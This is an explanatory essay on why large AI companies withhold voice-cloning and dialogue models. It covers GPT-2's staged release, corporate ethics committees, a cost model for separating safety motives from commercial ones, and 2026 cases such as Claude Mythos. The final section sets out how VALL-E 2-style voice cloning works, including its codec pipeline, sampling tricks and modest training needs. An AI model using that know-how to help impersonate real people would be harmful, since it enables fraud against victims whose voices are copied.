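# Why large companies keep voice-cloning and dialogue models unreleased, and how far safety explains it

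## What a company keeps back when it does not release a model

Since 2019, several large technology companies have built AI models that write text or imitate voices and then declined to release them to the public. Google kept a chatbot named LaMDA for internal use. Microsoft and OpenAI each held back software that can copy a person's voice. The companies often gave safety as the reason, but outsiders have suspected other reasons, including fear of embarrassment, an unfinished product and a wish to keep good technology from competitors.

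A generative model is an AI model that produces new text, speech, images or other content. It learns from many examples, and what it learns is stored as numbers called weights, of which there can be billions. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model without its maker. A dialogue system, or chatbot, is a generative model designed for open-ended conversation. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to produce new speech in that person's voice; some companies and journalists call it voice duplication or voice mimicry.

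### The parts of a release

A developer can release the parts of a model separately. The smallest step is a paper or blog post announcing what the model can do. The paper may also include enough detail about the method (the design of the network, the training settings, the amount of computing) for another laboratory to reproduce the model. The developer can also release code for running the finished model, code for training a new one, or both. The training data is often legally awkward to share because it can contain copyrighted or private material. The weights matter most for control, because once others have downloaded them, the developer cannot take them back or see how they are used.

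A developer can also let people use a model without releasing any part of it. A demo is a web page or app where visitors type a request and get a reply. Paid access usually runs through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers. Either way, the developer can log requests, limit their number and cut off a user. Access is called restricted if the developer allows only approved people or approved uses.

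These parts can be divided further. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and researchers together on such questions, points out that code for training a model on a single graphics chip has much less potential for misuse than code for training one on hundreds.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists competition, intellectual property and misuse as reasons developers withhold training code and technical detail. Because developers may withhold the same part for any of these reasons, an outsider cannot tell from missing code alone which one applied.

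### From fully closed to fully open

Irene Solaiman worked on release policy at OpenAI before moving to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. Her 2023 paper places releases on a six-level scale.

| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or only an announcement | Google's Imagen, DeepMind's Gopher |
| Staged release | Smaller or weaker versions first, stronger ones later | OpenAI's GPT-2 |
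| Hosted access | A web page or app for typing requests | Midjourney |
| API access | A connection from their own software | OpenAI's GPT-3 at launch |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other part | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Every part, including the training data | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Staged release fits a little awkwardly with the other five because it is a timetable rather than a state. It can also fail partway. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

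Solaiman placed prominent systems from 2018 to 2022 on the scale and found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end. More powerful models, especially those from large companies, tended to be closed. Google and DeepMind, both owned by Alphabet, accounted for the most closed systems, while OpenAI chose something in between more often than any other company.

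She offers two explanations: larger models may need more caution, and large companies are the ones able to build them. Model size and ownership are so closely linked in her data that it is impossible to tell from the pattern whether a company is being careful or secretive. The data also covers only announced systems, so there are probably more closed models than it shows.

Releases in the middle of the scale have since become more common. API access was the most common form of release among notable models tracked in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. A company can also release different models at different levels. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5, whose weights it keeps, and gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls most models of the second kind "open-weight"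 rather than "open source", the term people often use, because their developers keep the training code and data. Some releases still include everything. The Swiss release *Apertus 1.5* (2026) includes weights, code and a full list of public training datasets, though users must accept a use policy before downloading the models.

Who can use a model depends on more than its position on this scale. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes release, which makes a part of a model available, from access, which depends on whether people can use that part. It divides access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (interfaces and the skill a user needs) and utility (for example, which languages the model handles).

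In their comparison of four leading models, the "closed" GPT-4 was easier for most people to reach than Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta published. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. OpenAI never published GPT-4's weights, but customers could use the model through an API without buying any hardware.

Offering a model through a simple interface instead of releasing its weights can both help and harm safety. The interface lets malicious users with little technical skill use the model, but its operator can monitor them and block their access. Using downloaded weights takes more skill and money, but nobody monitors what users do with them.

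### Withholding and non-publication

Withholding a model is easily confused with not publishing the research behind it. A company withholds a model when it has a working one and chooses not to give outsiders general access to it. Non-publication means keeping back the paper, method, code or data.

In 2022, Google published a paper explaining how its image generator Imagen worked but gave outsiders no way to use it. They had to rely on the samples Google chose to show, and Solaiman warns that such samples can be cherry-picked, for instance by leaving out human faces.

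OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to today's leading chatbots to almost anyone, but they no longer disclose the models' training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, finds that the most capable systems are also the least transparent. According to Fudan University's summary of the survey, 80 of the 95 notable models that appeared in 2025 came without training code, and only four were fully open source.

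Releasing a model's weights and disclosing information about the model are separate choices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on how much they disclose, gave a high score to the AI company Writer, which does not release its weights, and low scores to some companies that do.

Whether a company withholds the model or the paper describing it gives some indication of its motive. Fear of what users would do with a model is an obvious reason to withhold the model, but a weaker reason to withhold the paper. Roughly the reverse is true of a company worried about rivals. The distinction is imperfect because a detailed method also helps a malicious group that has the means to build its own version. The Partnership on AI lists, among the risks of cautious publishing, that a company may protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility".

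### GPT-2 and the first public argument

Withholding models for safety became a public issue on 14 February 2019, when the research laboratory OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on text from eight million web pages to predict the next word. Given a few opening lines, it could continue them for several coherent paragraphs, though this usually took a few tries.

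OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It named misleading news articles, impersonation, automated abuse on social media, and spam and phishing. It published a technical paper, the code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model, but kept back the dataset, the training code and the weights of the larger models. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

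The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, quickly criticized how OpenAI had handled the model, but took no position on whether OpenAI should have released it. OpenAI had shown the full model to a few journalists before other researchers could examine it, which predictably led to sensational headlines. It had also published a bullet-point list of dangers instead of the rigorous risk assessment EFF wanted.

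EFF also rejected OpenAI's phrase "responsible disclosure", which comes from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a fix and then publishes. Convincing fake text has no such fix, and OpenAI had given no date for publishing. EFF worried more that the precedent might lead big private laboratories to conclude that withholding research was now acceptable. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which took the opposite side, replied that fake media had never been so easy to make and that developers had to start weighing misuse before they published.

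EFF was right about the missing plan, at least in February. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" only in May, when it published the second of the four sizes and began sharing the larger ones with selected research partners. It released the model with 124 million parameters in February (first giving the figure as 117 million), the one with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the one with 1.5 billion in November.

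Misuse was only part of the motive. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews, quotes a senior OpenAI employee who described the decision as partly "a symbolic thing". The staff wanted to change publishing habits before more dangerous models arrived. They had also seen Google researchers mention generating long, realistic articles as an exciting use of a similar model, and wanted to frame the subject before others did. This was still a concern about harm, but mostly harm from future models.

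*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI staff monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse of GPT-2. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the staff believed that press coverage of the announcement had set it off. They conceded that they could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing.

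Tests by outside partners had more mixed results. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got usable propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell study, readers rated the credibility of the largest model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the largest model's small gain over the next size down as a reason to release it. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's output, which the company judged too low to rely on a detector alone.

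Perhaps no misuse was visible for nine months because the delay gave people time to prepare, or perhaps because GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The monitoring results fit both explanations equally well, because for most of that period the public had only the smaller versions.

OpenAI was also losing control over when a model like GPT-2 would become public. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. That month two graduate students at Brown University put online a model the size of the largest GPT-2, which they had trained on free computing time from Google. In September Salesforce published a slightly larger one. Shevlane estimates that staged release kept a comparable model from malicious users for about four to seven months.

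Other companies still followed the example. In August 2019 the chipmaker NVIDIA published the paper and training code for an 8.3-billion-parameter model related to GPT-2, but not the weights. In early 2020 Google researchers described a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters and withheld its weights, citing safety and bias, and Microsoft announced a 17-billion-parameter language model that it did not share. An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that Microsoft was worried about the risks of generated text and NVIDIA about bad publicity. This evidence is second-hand, because Shevlane could not get interviews with the researchers on these projects.

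### Who decides inside a large company

According to the same employee, OpenAI's release decisions grew out of staff trying a model and discussing what it did. Larger companies have ethics committees. Microsoft set one up in 2017 to review new services, and Google and IBM followed in 2018. Little was known about the committees' rulings until September 2021, when the companies' AI ethics chiefs described several in interviews for Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control*.

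Another Google committee, made up of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, reviewed possible deals for the company's cloud-computing business. In September 2020 a financial firm asked for an AI system for deciding whom to lend to. Google's cloud unit expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted to enter it. The following month the committee unanimously rejected the project, reasoning that a system trained on past lending would repeat past discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups. It then barred all deals involving creditworthiness until the company could resolve such concerns, but told the sales team that the unit hoped to enter the field someday.

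The Advanced Technology Review Council, made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, ranked above it and had authority across the whole company. In 2020 the council held back new services that read people's emotions from their faces, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. A second cloud committee then began reviewing an older Google service, on sale since 2015, that sorted photographs by four expressions: joy, sorrow, anger and surprise.

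Microsoft's Sensitive Uses panel drew on specialists in human rights, data science and engineering, and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. The panel spent more than two years on a voice-cloning product, Custom Neural Voice, before clearing it with restrictions. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, IBM's board of about 20 department leaders turned down a client who wanted facial recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings, reasoning that manual checks would be enough and would intrude less on privacy.

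Research papers go through a separate review at company laboratories, which can block publication, a power that university departments mostly lack. This review can keep hazardous methods private, but it can also keep criticism private. In 2020 Google's reviewers asked one of its researchers, Timnit Gebru, to hold off publishing a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said the paper fell short of its academic standards, but many onlookers suspected that the company wanted to suppress the subject. Gebru left Google in the dispute.

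Google's credit ruling is fairly good evidence that a committee can cost its employer money, since the company gave up business it wanted. But the accounts come from the people who run the committees, and rights activists told Reuters that such bodies cannot be truly independent and that competitive pressure limits what they disclose. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe thought a transparent and independent company committee might be better than any other solution, but did not think it was realistic. The companies said that acting responsibly was in their financial interest. If so, a committee's veto can serve both the public and the shareholders, and the ruling alone is not enough to tell which of them the members had in mind.

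## How to tell a safety motive from the other reasons

Most decisions to withhold a model are as ambiguous as Google's refusal of the lending deal, so it helps to define the possible reasons narrowly enough that each predicts different behaviour.

### Six explanations

A company has a safety motive when concern about harm to people outside the company changes its release decision. An executive's worry about fraud victims, however sincere, makes no difference if the model would have stayed unreleased anyway because it was too expensive to sell. The harm can come from misuse, from false or abusive output, or from a dangerous capability such as hacking.

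Reputational risk is the trust or business a company expects to lose if a released model behaves badly. A reputational motive differs from a safety motive only in whose loss the company wants to prevent, and the same event often causes both losses. For example, a chatbot that insults a customer hurts the customer and embarrasses the company.

Product readiness means that the model is accurate, reliable and cheap enough to serve as a product. A harmless model can still fall short, for instance if each conversation costs more than anyone would pay.

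Commercial advantage covers both keeping methods from rivals and protecting an existing business that the new model might undercut. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), published a year before GPT-2, says that researchers who withheld AI results at that time usually did so to protect intellectual property, because they did not want others to beat them to their next result.

A company can also withhold a model for publicity, since calling a model too dangerous to release makes it sound impressive. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* says the caution may be justified but has "elements of a publicity stunt", and compares the case to GPT-2.

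Finally, a government may order or ask a company to hold a model back. According to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI reportedly limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the US government's request. A request leaves the company some choice, so any of the other motives may also influence its decision.

One way to keep the explanations apart is to ask what would have to change before the company released the model.

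| Explanation | What would lead the company to release |
|---|---|
| Safety motive | Less expected harm to outsiders, even if the company's own risks stay the same |
| Reputational risk | Less blame for the company, even if outsiders suffer as much |
| Product readiness | A more accurate, more reliable or cheaper model |
| Commercial advantage | Rivals learning the method anyway, or the old business losing its value |
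| Publicity | A launch that would attract more attention than secrecy does |
| Government order | The government withdrawing it |

The reasons for withholding a model have to outweigh the reasons to publish, which are strong. A convincing demonstration attracts staff, investors and users. Researchers want credit for their work, and many believe that science should be open. A laboratory may also expect somebody else to publish soon and prefer to shape the field itself. Besides the reasons for withholding already given, a company may want to keep regulators from noticing how capable its models have become, or may avoid publishing anything that speeds up AI research in general if it thinks further advances are risky.

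Publishing can be as self-interested as withholding. In 2019, NVIDIA released training code, which gave other people a reason to train models on its chips. It kept the weights, which would have let them use a model without training one themselves.

### A strict standard for restraint

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* from AI Impacts, a group that researches how AI may develop, collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but did not pursue it, because of concerns about downsides that "wouldn’t directly affect that actor". By this standard, a company that withholds a chatbot to avoid a scandal has not resisted a temptation, because the scandal would hurt the company itself.

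AI Impacts has investigated three cases outside AI, and its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* gives rough estimates of what was at stake. Cooling the planet by geoengineering might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition from scientists and environmental groups has hindered the necessary experiments. Some countries have forgone nuclear power worth perhaps $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Deliberately infecting volunteers could have sped up COVID-19 vaccines, but drug companies and ethics boards did not do this, and the estimated loss was at least $1 trillion and 100,000 lives.

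Even these cases may not meet the standard. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives the main reason for doubt: it is unclear who could have captured the value. An earlier vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer and Moderna might not have earned much more from it, because demand was not changing that quickly. If so, the companies had little temptation to resist. It is clearer that a company could profit from a chatbot it could sell, though outsiders don't know how much it expected to earn.

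The vaccine case also shows that people in an institution meant to protect others can be cautious for selfish reasons. Ethics boards take the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly, but they get little credit if it goes well, and nobody holds them to account for rejecting a good one. Members of a company's review committee may face similar incentives, and could veto a release more to protect their own careers than to protect the public or the company.

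Companies can also misjudge a model's value. AI Impacts keeps a separate list of actors who passed up a gain for reasons other than conscience, and suggests the "AI winters", when interest in the field collapsed, as a possible example. A company that saw no market for a model would leave it unreleased even if it had no safety concerns.

### A rule with invented numbers

The difficulty of reading motives from behaviour is easier to see with a little arithmetic. The following rule is an illustration, and no company is known to use it. Suppose that a firm releases a model if

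R > pL + K + wpH

Here R is what the firm expects to gain from the release, p is the chance of a serious failure, L is the firm's own loss if that happens, and K is the value of keeping the model secret. H is the harm a failure would do to outsiders, and w is how much the firm cares about that harm, with 0 meaning it ignores the harm and 1 meaning it counts other people's losses as much as its own.

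If R = 100, L = 300, K = 10 and H = 400, all in millions of dollars, and p = 0.2, then the firm's own expected costs are 0.2 × 300 + 10 = 70, and the expected harm to outsiders is 0.2 × 400 = 80. The firm releases the model if 100 > 70 + 80w, or w < 0.375, so if it withholds the model, w must be at least 0.375. Withholding it would be a resisted temptation in AI Impacts' sense, because a purely selfish firm would have released the model and expected to gain $30 million.

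Now a rival launches a similar product. Staying out of the market now costs the firm more, so R rises to 130 and the firm releases its model. That implies 130 > 70 + 80w, or w below 0.75. An observer who knew all the other numbers could conclude that this firm cares about outsiders, but less than about itself.

Suppose instead that L is 500 because the firm has a famous name to lose. Its own expected costs are now 0.2 × 500 + 10 = 110. Even if it gives outsiders no weight (w = 0), it makes the same two decisions as before, withholding the model when R is 100 and releasing it when R is 130. Any w below 0.25 would also produce these decisions. A more valuable secret has the same effect. If L is 300 again and K rises to 50, the firm's own costs are still 110.

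An observer cannot tell a company's motive from its behaviour without also knowing roughly what the company stood to lose and what its secrets were worth. Companies seldom publish such estimates.

The other explanations fit the rule fairly easily. Publicity adds a gain from withholding, a government order overrides the calculation, and an unfinished product has a low R and probably a high p. Improving the product makes the motives harder to distinguish, because a lower p reduces both the firm's expected loss and the expected harm to outsiders. If further work cuts p to 0.1 in the original example, the firm releases the model whenever 100 > 40 + 40w, which holds for both w = 0 and w = 1. Either firm would therefore tell the public that it will release the model once it has fixed it.

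The rule is too simple because it uses a single failure for both kinds of loss, and the failures that embarrass a company are often not the ones that do most harm. If a chatbot makes a racist joke, the screenshots spread within hours and everyone knows whose chatbot it was. If a criminal uses a cloned voice to empty a pensioner's bank account, the victim may never learn which software made the voice. A company worried about its reputation therefore has more reason to fear the joke, even though the fraud does more harm to outsiders. Caution about harm that nobody could trace to the company is unusually good evidence of a safety motive.

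### What the decision cost

Statements of good intent are weak evidence because anyone can make them. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, considers two agents who make the same ethical commitment, one sincerely and the other to please customers and regulators. Observers cannot see intentions, but they can look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it would be hard to catch, because a slow gazelle cannot easily do the same. A poisonous frog's bright colours are a weaker signal, because harmless frogs can copy them.

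If a signal is easy to fake, a cost can do some of the same work. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals in a 2023 brief as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through. The price may be political, reputational or monetary. CSET distinguishes four mechanisms:

- tying hands, by making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break
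- sunk costs, which the sender accepts from the start
- instalment costs, which it pays later
- reducible costs, which it pays up front but may recover over time

When a company keeps a saleable model off the market, most of the cost is the sales it loses each month. The first test of a safety motive is whether the company bore this kind of cost.

Withholding a model can cost a company much less than it appears to. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would delay its newest model by six weeks to develop better protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). How much the delay costs Anthropic depends on whether customers leave or keep paying for its current models in the meantime. OpenAI scrapped a release in September 2026, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety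 concerns* (2026). Scrapping a release would normally cost more than delaying one, but not if the model was mediocre or a better one was nearly ready. Favourable publicity can also offset part of the loss.

Withholding a model may not remain a useful sign of concern for safety, either. Rosenstock points out that once people reward a signal, others start sending it for the reward. If journalists and regulators praise companies for withholding models, more companies that aren't particularly worried about the public will withhold theirs.

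### What happens after a rival releases

Google changed course on its chatbot after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and sceptics commonly cite this kind of reversal as evidence against a safety motive. They reason that a model does not become less dangerous because a competitor has one too. But a company protecting its reputation or its secrets then has good reason to release its model, because the public has become used to the technology's faults and the secret is worth less.

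But a rival's release can also reduce the harm a company would add by releasing its own model. If criminals can already get a voice cloner elsewhere, a second one may not help them much. In the example above, a firm with w = 1, which cares about outsiders as much as itself, withholds at first because its own costs of 70 plus the outsiders' expected harm of 80 exceed the gain of 100. Suppose a rival's launch cuts H, now the additional harm, from 400 to 100. The total falls to 70 + 20 = 90, so the firm releases the model, even though R and w have not changed.

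The leading developers have written this argument into their policies. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. The stated reason, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), is that such a release could raise the baseline risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

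Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one company paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the cautious company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic promises to delay a "highly capable" model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. "Highly capable" roughly means able to replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

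The argument may well be right, but it is also convenient, because it justifies releasing a model just when competition makes release most profitable. A reversal after a rival's launch is therefore only weak evidence against a safety motive. The evidence is stronger if the company skipped steps it had promised, for instance by lowering its safeguards without saying so. If a company keeps withholding a model after rivals have released theirs, that is evidence for a safety motive, provided the model was good enough to compete.

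### Which parts the company kept back

A company worried about misuse has more reason to withhold a model than a paper about it, and Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits that pattern. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 the company published a 244-page system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, but kept the model from the public. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could get ahead before others developed similar abilities.

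A company that mainly feared bad press would be unlikely to have advertised what its model could do, though one that wanted attention might have. The document's length is also weak evidence of whether the company was protecting commercial secrets, because a developer can describe a model's dangers at length without explaining how to train it.

Missing code is harder to interpret, though a pattern across many papers helps a little. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, came with code less often when a higher share of their authors were from industry, in every year of the data. Worries about misuse cannot easily explain the whole difference because, according to the study, universities may also hesitate over risky models for fear of what funders and colleagues will think. The difference suggests that commercial motives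 play a part, but it does not show how large a part.

The most troubling possibility is that a company withholds evidence against itself. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020) warned that if research revealed a risk in a model, those with a stake in the model could suppress the finding and call it a responsible release strategy. Readers can therefore ask who could have used the withheld information. Instructions for removing a model's safeguards would mostly help attackers, whereas figures on how often the safeguards fail would also help critics and customers.

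### Conditions for release

If a company is withholding a model until it is safe, it should be able to say in advance what would make it safe enough. Outsiders can then check whether the model met that condition before its release. Conditions stated only afterwards are much weaker evidence of a safety motive. When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, Solaiman and colleagues cited positive uses, minimal evidence of planned misuse, and new research on detection and bias as reasons for confidence. These reasons were sensible, but OpenAI had not published them as testable conditions for release when it withheld the model in February 2019.

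Anthropic attached a date and a condition to its six-week delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". OpenAI offered nothing this specific at first for GPT-2, though Anthropic alone decides whether its condition is met.

Sometimes a company's condition for release has to be inferred from what changed before the release. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* on 9 June 2026 that Anthropic was making Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, generally available about two months after judging Mythos too dangerous to release. A second model, Claude Mythos 5, went only to vetted partners. New safeguards in those two months would support the safety explanation, while new competition without better safeguards would count against it.

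Companies can drop their written safety policies or build exceptions into them, so even conditions set before anyone knows which model will trigger them may not show that safety is the motive. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research centre GovAI, describe how the company dropped this commitment and why it had been less firm than it looked. The first version of the policy, from 2023, allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless developer. The second widened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Many readers still took the commitment to be binding, and Anthropic did not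 correct them.

A strict condition can also distort the evidence about whether it has been met. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing it would have required expensive protections or even a pause. Williams and Freund think honesty about this is better than a promise the company would not keep, but they regret the loss of a credible signal, since a real pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They also object that under the new policy the company still largely sets its own goals and grades its own work.

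### What people say in private

Lawyers and press officers review companies' public statements, so it is useful to compare them with what employees say elsewhere. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported, from more than two dozen sources, that staff at both companies were worried about unreleased models. Their fear suggests that the companies' public warnings are not only marketing.

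Anonymous accounts from employees show that some staff are really concerned about safety, but not that their concern decides what the company releases. Rosenstock makes a similar point about ethical principles, which can be useless as a guide to how a company will behave even if the people who wrote them were sincere. Anonymous sources are also self-selected, since employees who think a model is safe have less reason to call a journalist.

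Private testimony is more useful when it comes from the people who made the decision and when it differs from the official account. The OpenAI employee who told Shevlane that withholding GPT-2 was partly symbolic admitted something the announcement had left out. Internal messages from before a decision would be better still, because they were written to persuade colleagues rather than the public, but they seldom come out except through a court case or a leak.

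Employees' silence is hard to interpret, because they may have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. Anthropic has promised in its policy not to use such agreements in ways that could stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. If a company has made no such promise, a lack of complaints from its staff is only weak evidence that its public explanation is true.

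## How voice cloning works and what its makers fear

Microsoft and OpenAI both warned of misuse when they kept voice-cloning models from the public. How far that concern explains their decisions depends partly on how convincing the cloned voices are and whether any safeguard short of withholding the models would prevent abuse.

### Turning a recording into a description of a voice

Text-to-speech software used to need tens of minutes of recordings from each person whose voice it produced. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that needed only a few seconds. The system consisted of three separately trained neural networks.

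The speaker encoder turns a recording into 256 numbers that describe the voice. Google trained it to judge whether two recordings came from the same person, using 36 million short voice-search clips from 18,000 people. To do this well, it must produce similar numbers for two recordings of one voice, whatever the words or background noise, and different numbers for different voices. The clips needed no transcripts, which made a large training set much cheaper.

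The synthesizer takes the 256 numbers and a written text and produces a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time. The vocoder turns the spectrogram into sound. To clone a new voice, a user runs the encoder once on a short recording and can then reuse the numbers with any text, without retraining anything. When the researchers gave the synthesizer random numbers instead, it produced natural-sounding speech in voices that did not belong to any real person.

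The clones were recognisable but not very close to the real speaker. In one test, listeners rated their similarity at 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, and recordings of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25. The system reproduced pitch well but often missed the speaker's accent and rhythm.

Jia and colleagues warned that someone could use voice cloning to impersonate people without their consent. To address this risk, they tested whether speaker-recognition software could tell the clones from the real voices. It nearly always could, and they concluded that nobody would confuse a clone with a real speaker.

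### Predicting speech like text

Newer systems replace the fixed description with a method borrowed from language models. A neural audio codec, which is a compression program, cuts sound into very short steps and replaces each step with a few whole numbers, called codes. Each code identifies an entry in a learned list of sound patterns, and a decoder can turn the codes back into sound. A language model can learn to predict these codes much as GPT-2 predicts words.

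Google's *AudioLM* (2022) used this idea to continue a recording. Given three seconds of speech, it generated another seven in the same voice, without any written text. Ten listeners judged whether 100 clips, half of them real, were real or generated. They were right 51.2 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. Google had ruled out this resemblance to a real speaker in 2018, but it was now close enough to fool people, at least in short clips.

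Microsoft added text. Its first VALL-E model, described in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), could speak any sentence in the voice of a short sample, and also copied the speaker's emotion and the sound of the room. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, improved on it with a model that works as follows:

1. The codec turns the sample into codes, eight for each step of about 13 milliseconds. Three seconds of speech become roughly 1,800 codes. The first code in each step gives the rough shape of the sound, and the other seven add detail.
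2. The user supplies a transcript of the sample, followed by the new text.
3. One network takes the text and the sample's first codes and predicts the first code of each new step, one after another. It treats the sample as the opening of a recording that it has to continue, so it continues in the same voice.
4. A second network fills in the other seven codes, one layer at a time for the whole passage.
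5. A decoder turns all the codes into sound.

Training adjusts the first network's weights to minimise −Σ log p(c_t | c_1, …, c_t−1, x), where c_t is the first code at step t and x is the text. This makes the codes of real recordings as probable as possible, given the text and the earlier codes.

At each step this network produces a probability for every possible code, and the program picks a code. If it picks only among the most probable codes, the speech is stable, but the model can get stuck in a loop, such as endless silence. Picking from the full range avoids the loop but sometimes garbles words. VALL-E 2 combines the two methods in what is called repetition-aware sampling. It first picks among the most probable codes, then checks how often that code occurs among the last ten. If the code makes up more than a tenth of them, the program picks again from the full range. In one test, this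 change cut the share of words that transcription software got wrong from 3.1 to 1.5 per cent.

Grouped code modelling speeds up the system by predicting several consecutive steps at once. Groups of two halved the sequence length and left the error rate at 1.5 per cent. Groups of eight raised the error rate to 4.2 per cent and made the voice less like the speaker's.

Training a voice-cloning model doesn't take exceptional resources. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on 50,000 hours of audiobooks with 16 graphics chips, and training on a fifth of the data gave similar results on one of their two test sets.

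OpenAI's Voice Engine uses another method, diffusion. According to *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the model starts with random noise and gradually removes it until what remains matches how the speaker would say the text. The model needs a 15-second sample of the speaker's voice.

### What "human parity" covers

Microsoft announced that VALL-E 2 had reached "human parity". Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* defines this as beating real recordings on accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker, and adds that the conclusion rests on only two datasets, LibriSpeech and VCTK. LibriSpeech consists of audiobook readings, and VCTK contains readings by 108 people with a wide range of English accents. Twenty native speakers of American English rated clips for 40 speakers from LibriSpeech and 60 from VCTK.

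The table gives results for the version of VALL-E 2 without grouping. The software measurements allow one attempt at each clip.

| Test | Real speech | VALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, similarity according to listeners (1 to 5) | 4.13 | 4.61 |
| LibriSpeech, similarity according to software (−1 to 1) | 0.779 | 0.643 |
| LibriSpeech, words transcribed wrongly | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| VCTK with 3-second samples, similarity according to listeners | 4.47 | 4.42 |
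| VCTK with 3-second samples, similarity according to software | 0.623 | 0.447 |
| VCTK with 3-second samples, words transcribed wrongly | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| VCTK with 10-second samples, similarity according to listeners | 4.74 | 3.95 |

The claim is strongest for naturalness. Listeners put VALL-E 2 level with real speech on LibriSpeech and slightly ahead on VCTK.

Listeners compared each clip with the sample, so a clone that copies the speaker's manner in that sample can be rated as more similar to it than a real recording in which the same person speaks differently. Audiobook readers vary their voices more than most people, and Jia and colleagues noted that some in LibriSpeech even imitate voices of another gender.

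The result is less consistent on VCTK. With three-second samples, a version that used groups of two scored 4.47, the same as real speech, but with ten-second samples both versions scored lower than real speech. VALL-E 2 beat real speech on word accuracy on VCTK only when the researchers generated each clip five times and kept the best. The clones scored lower than real speech on the software's similarity measure throughout, although the codec alone accounts for nearly half of the gap on LibriSpeech.

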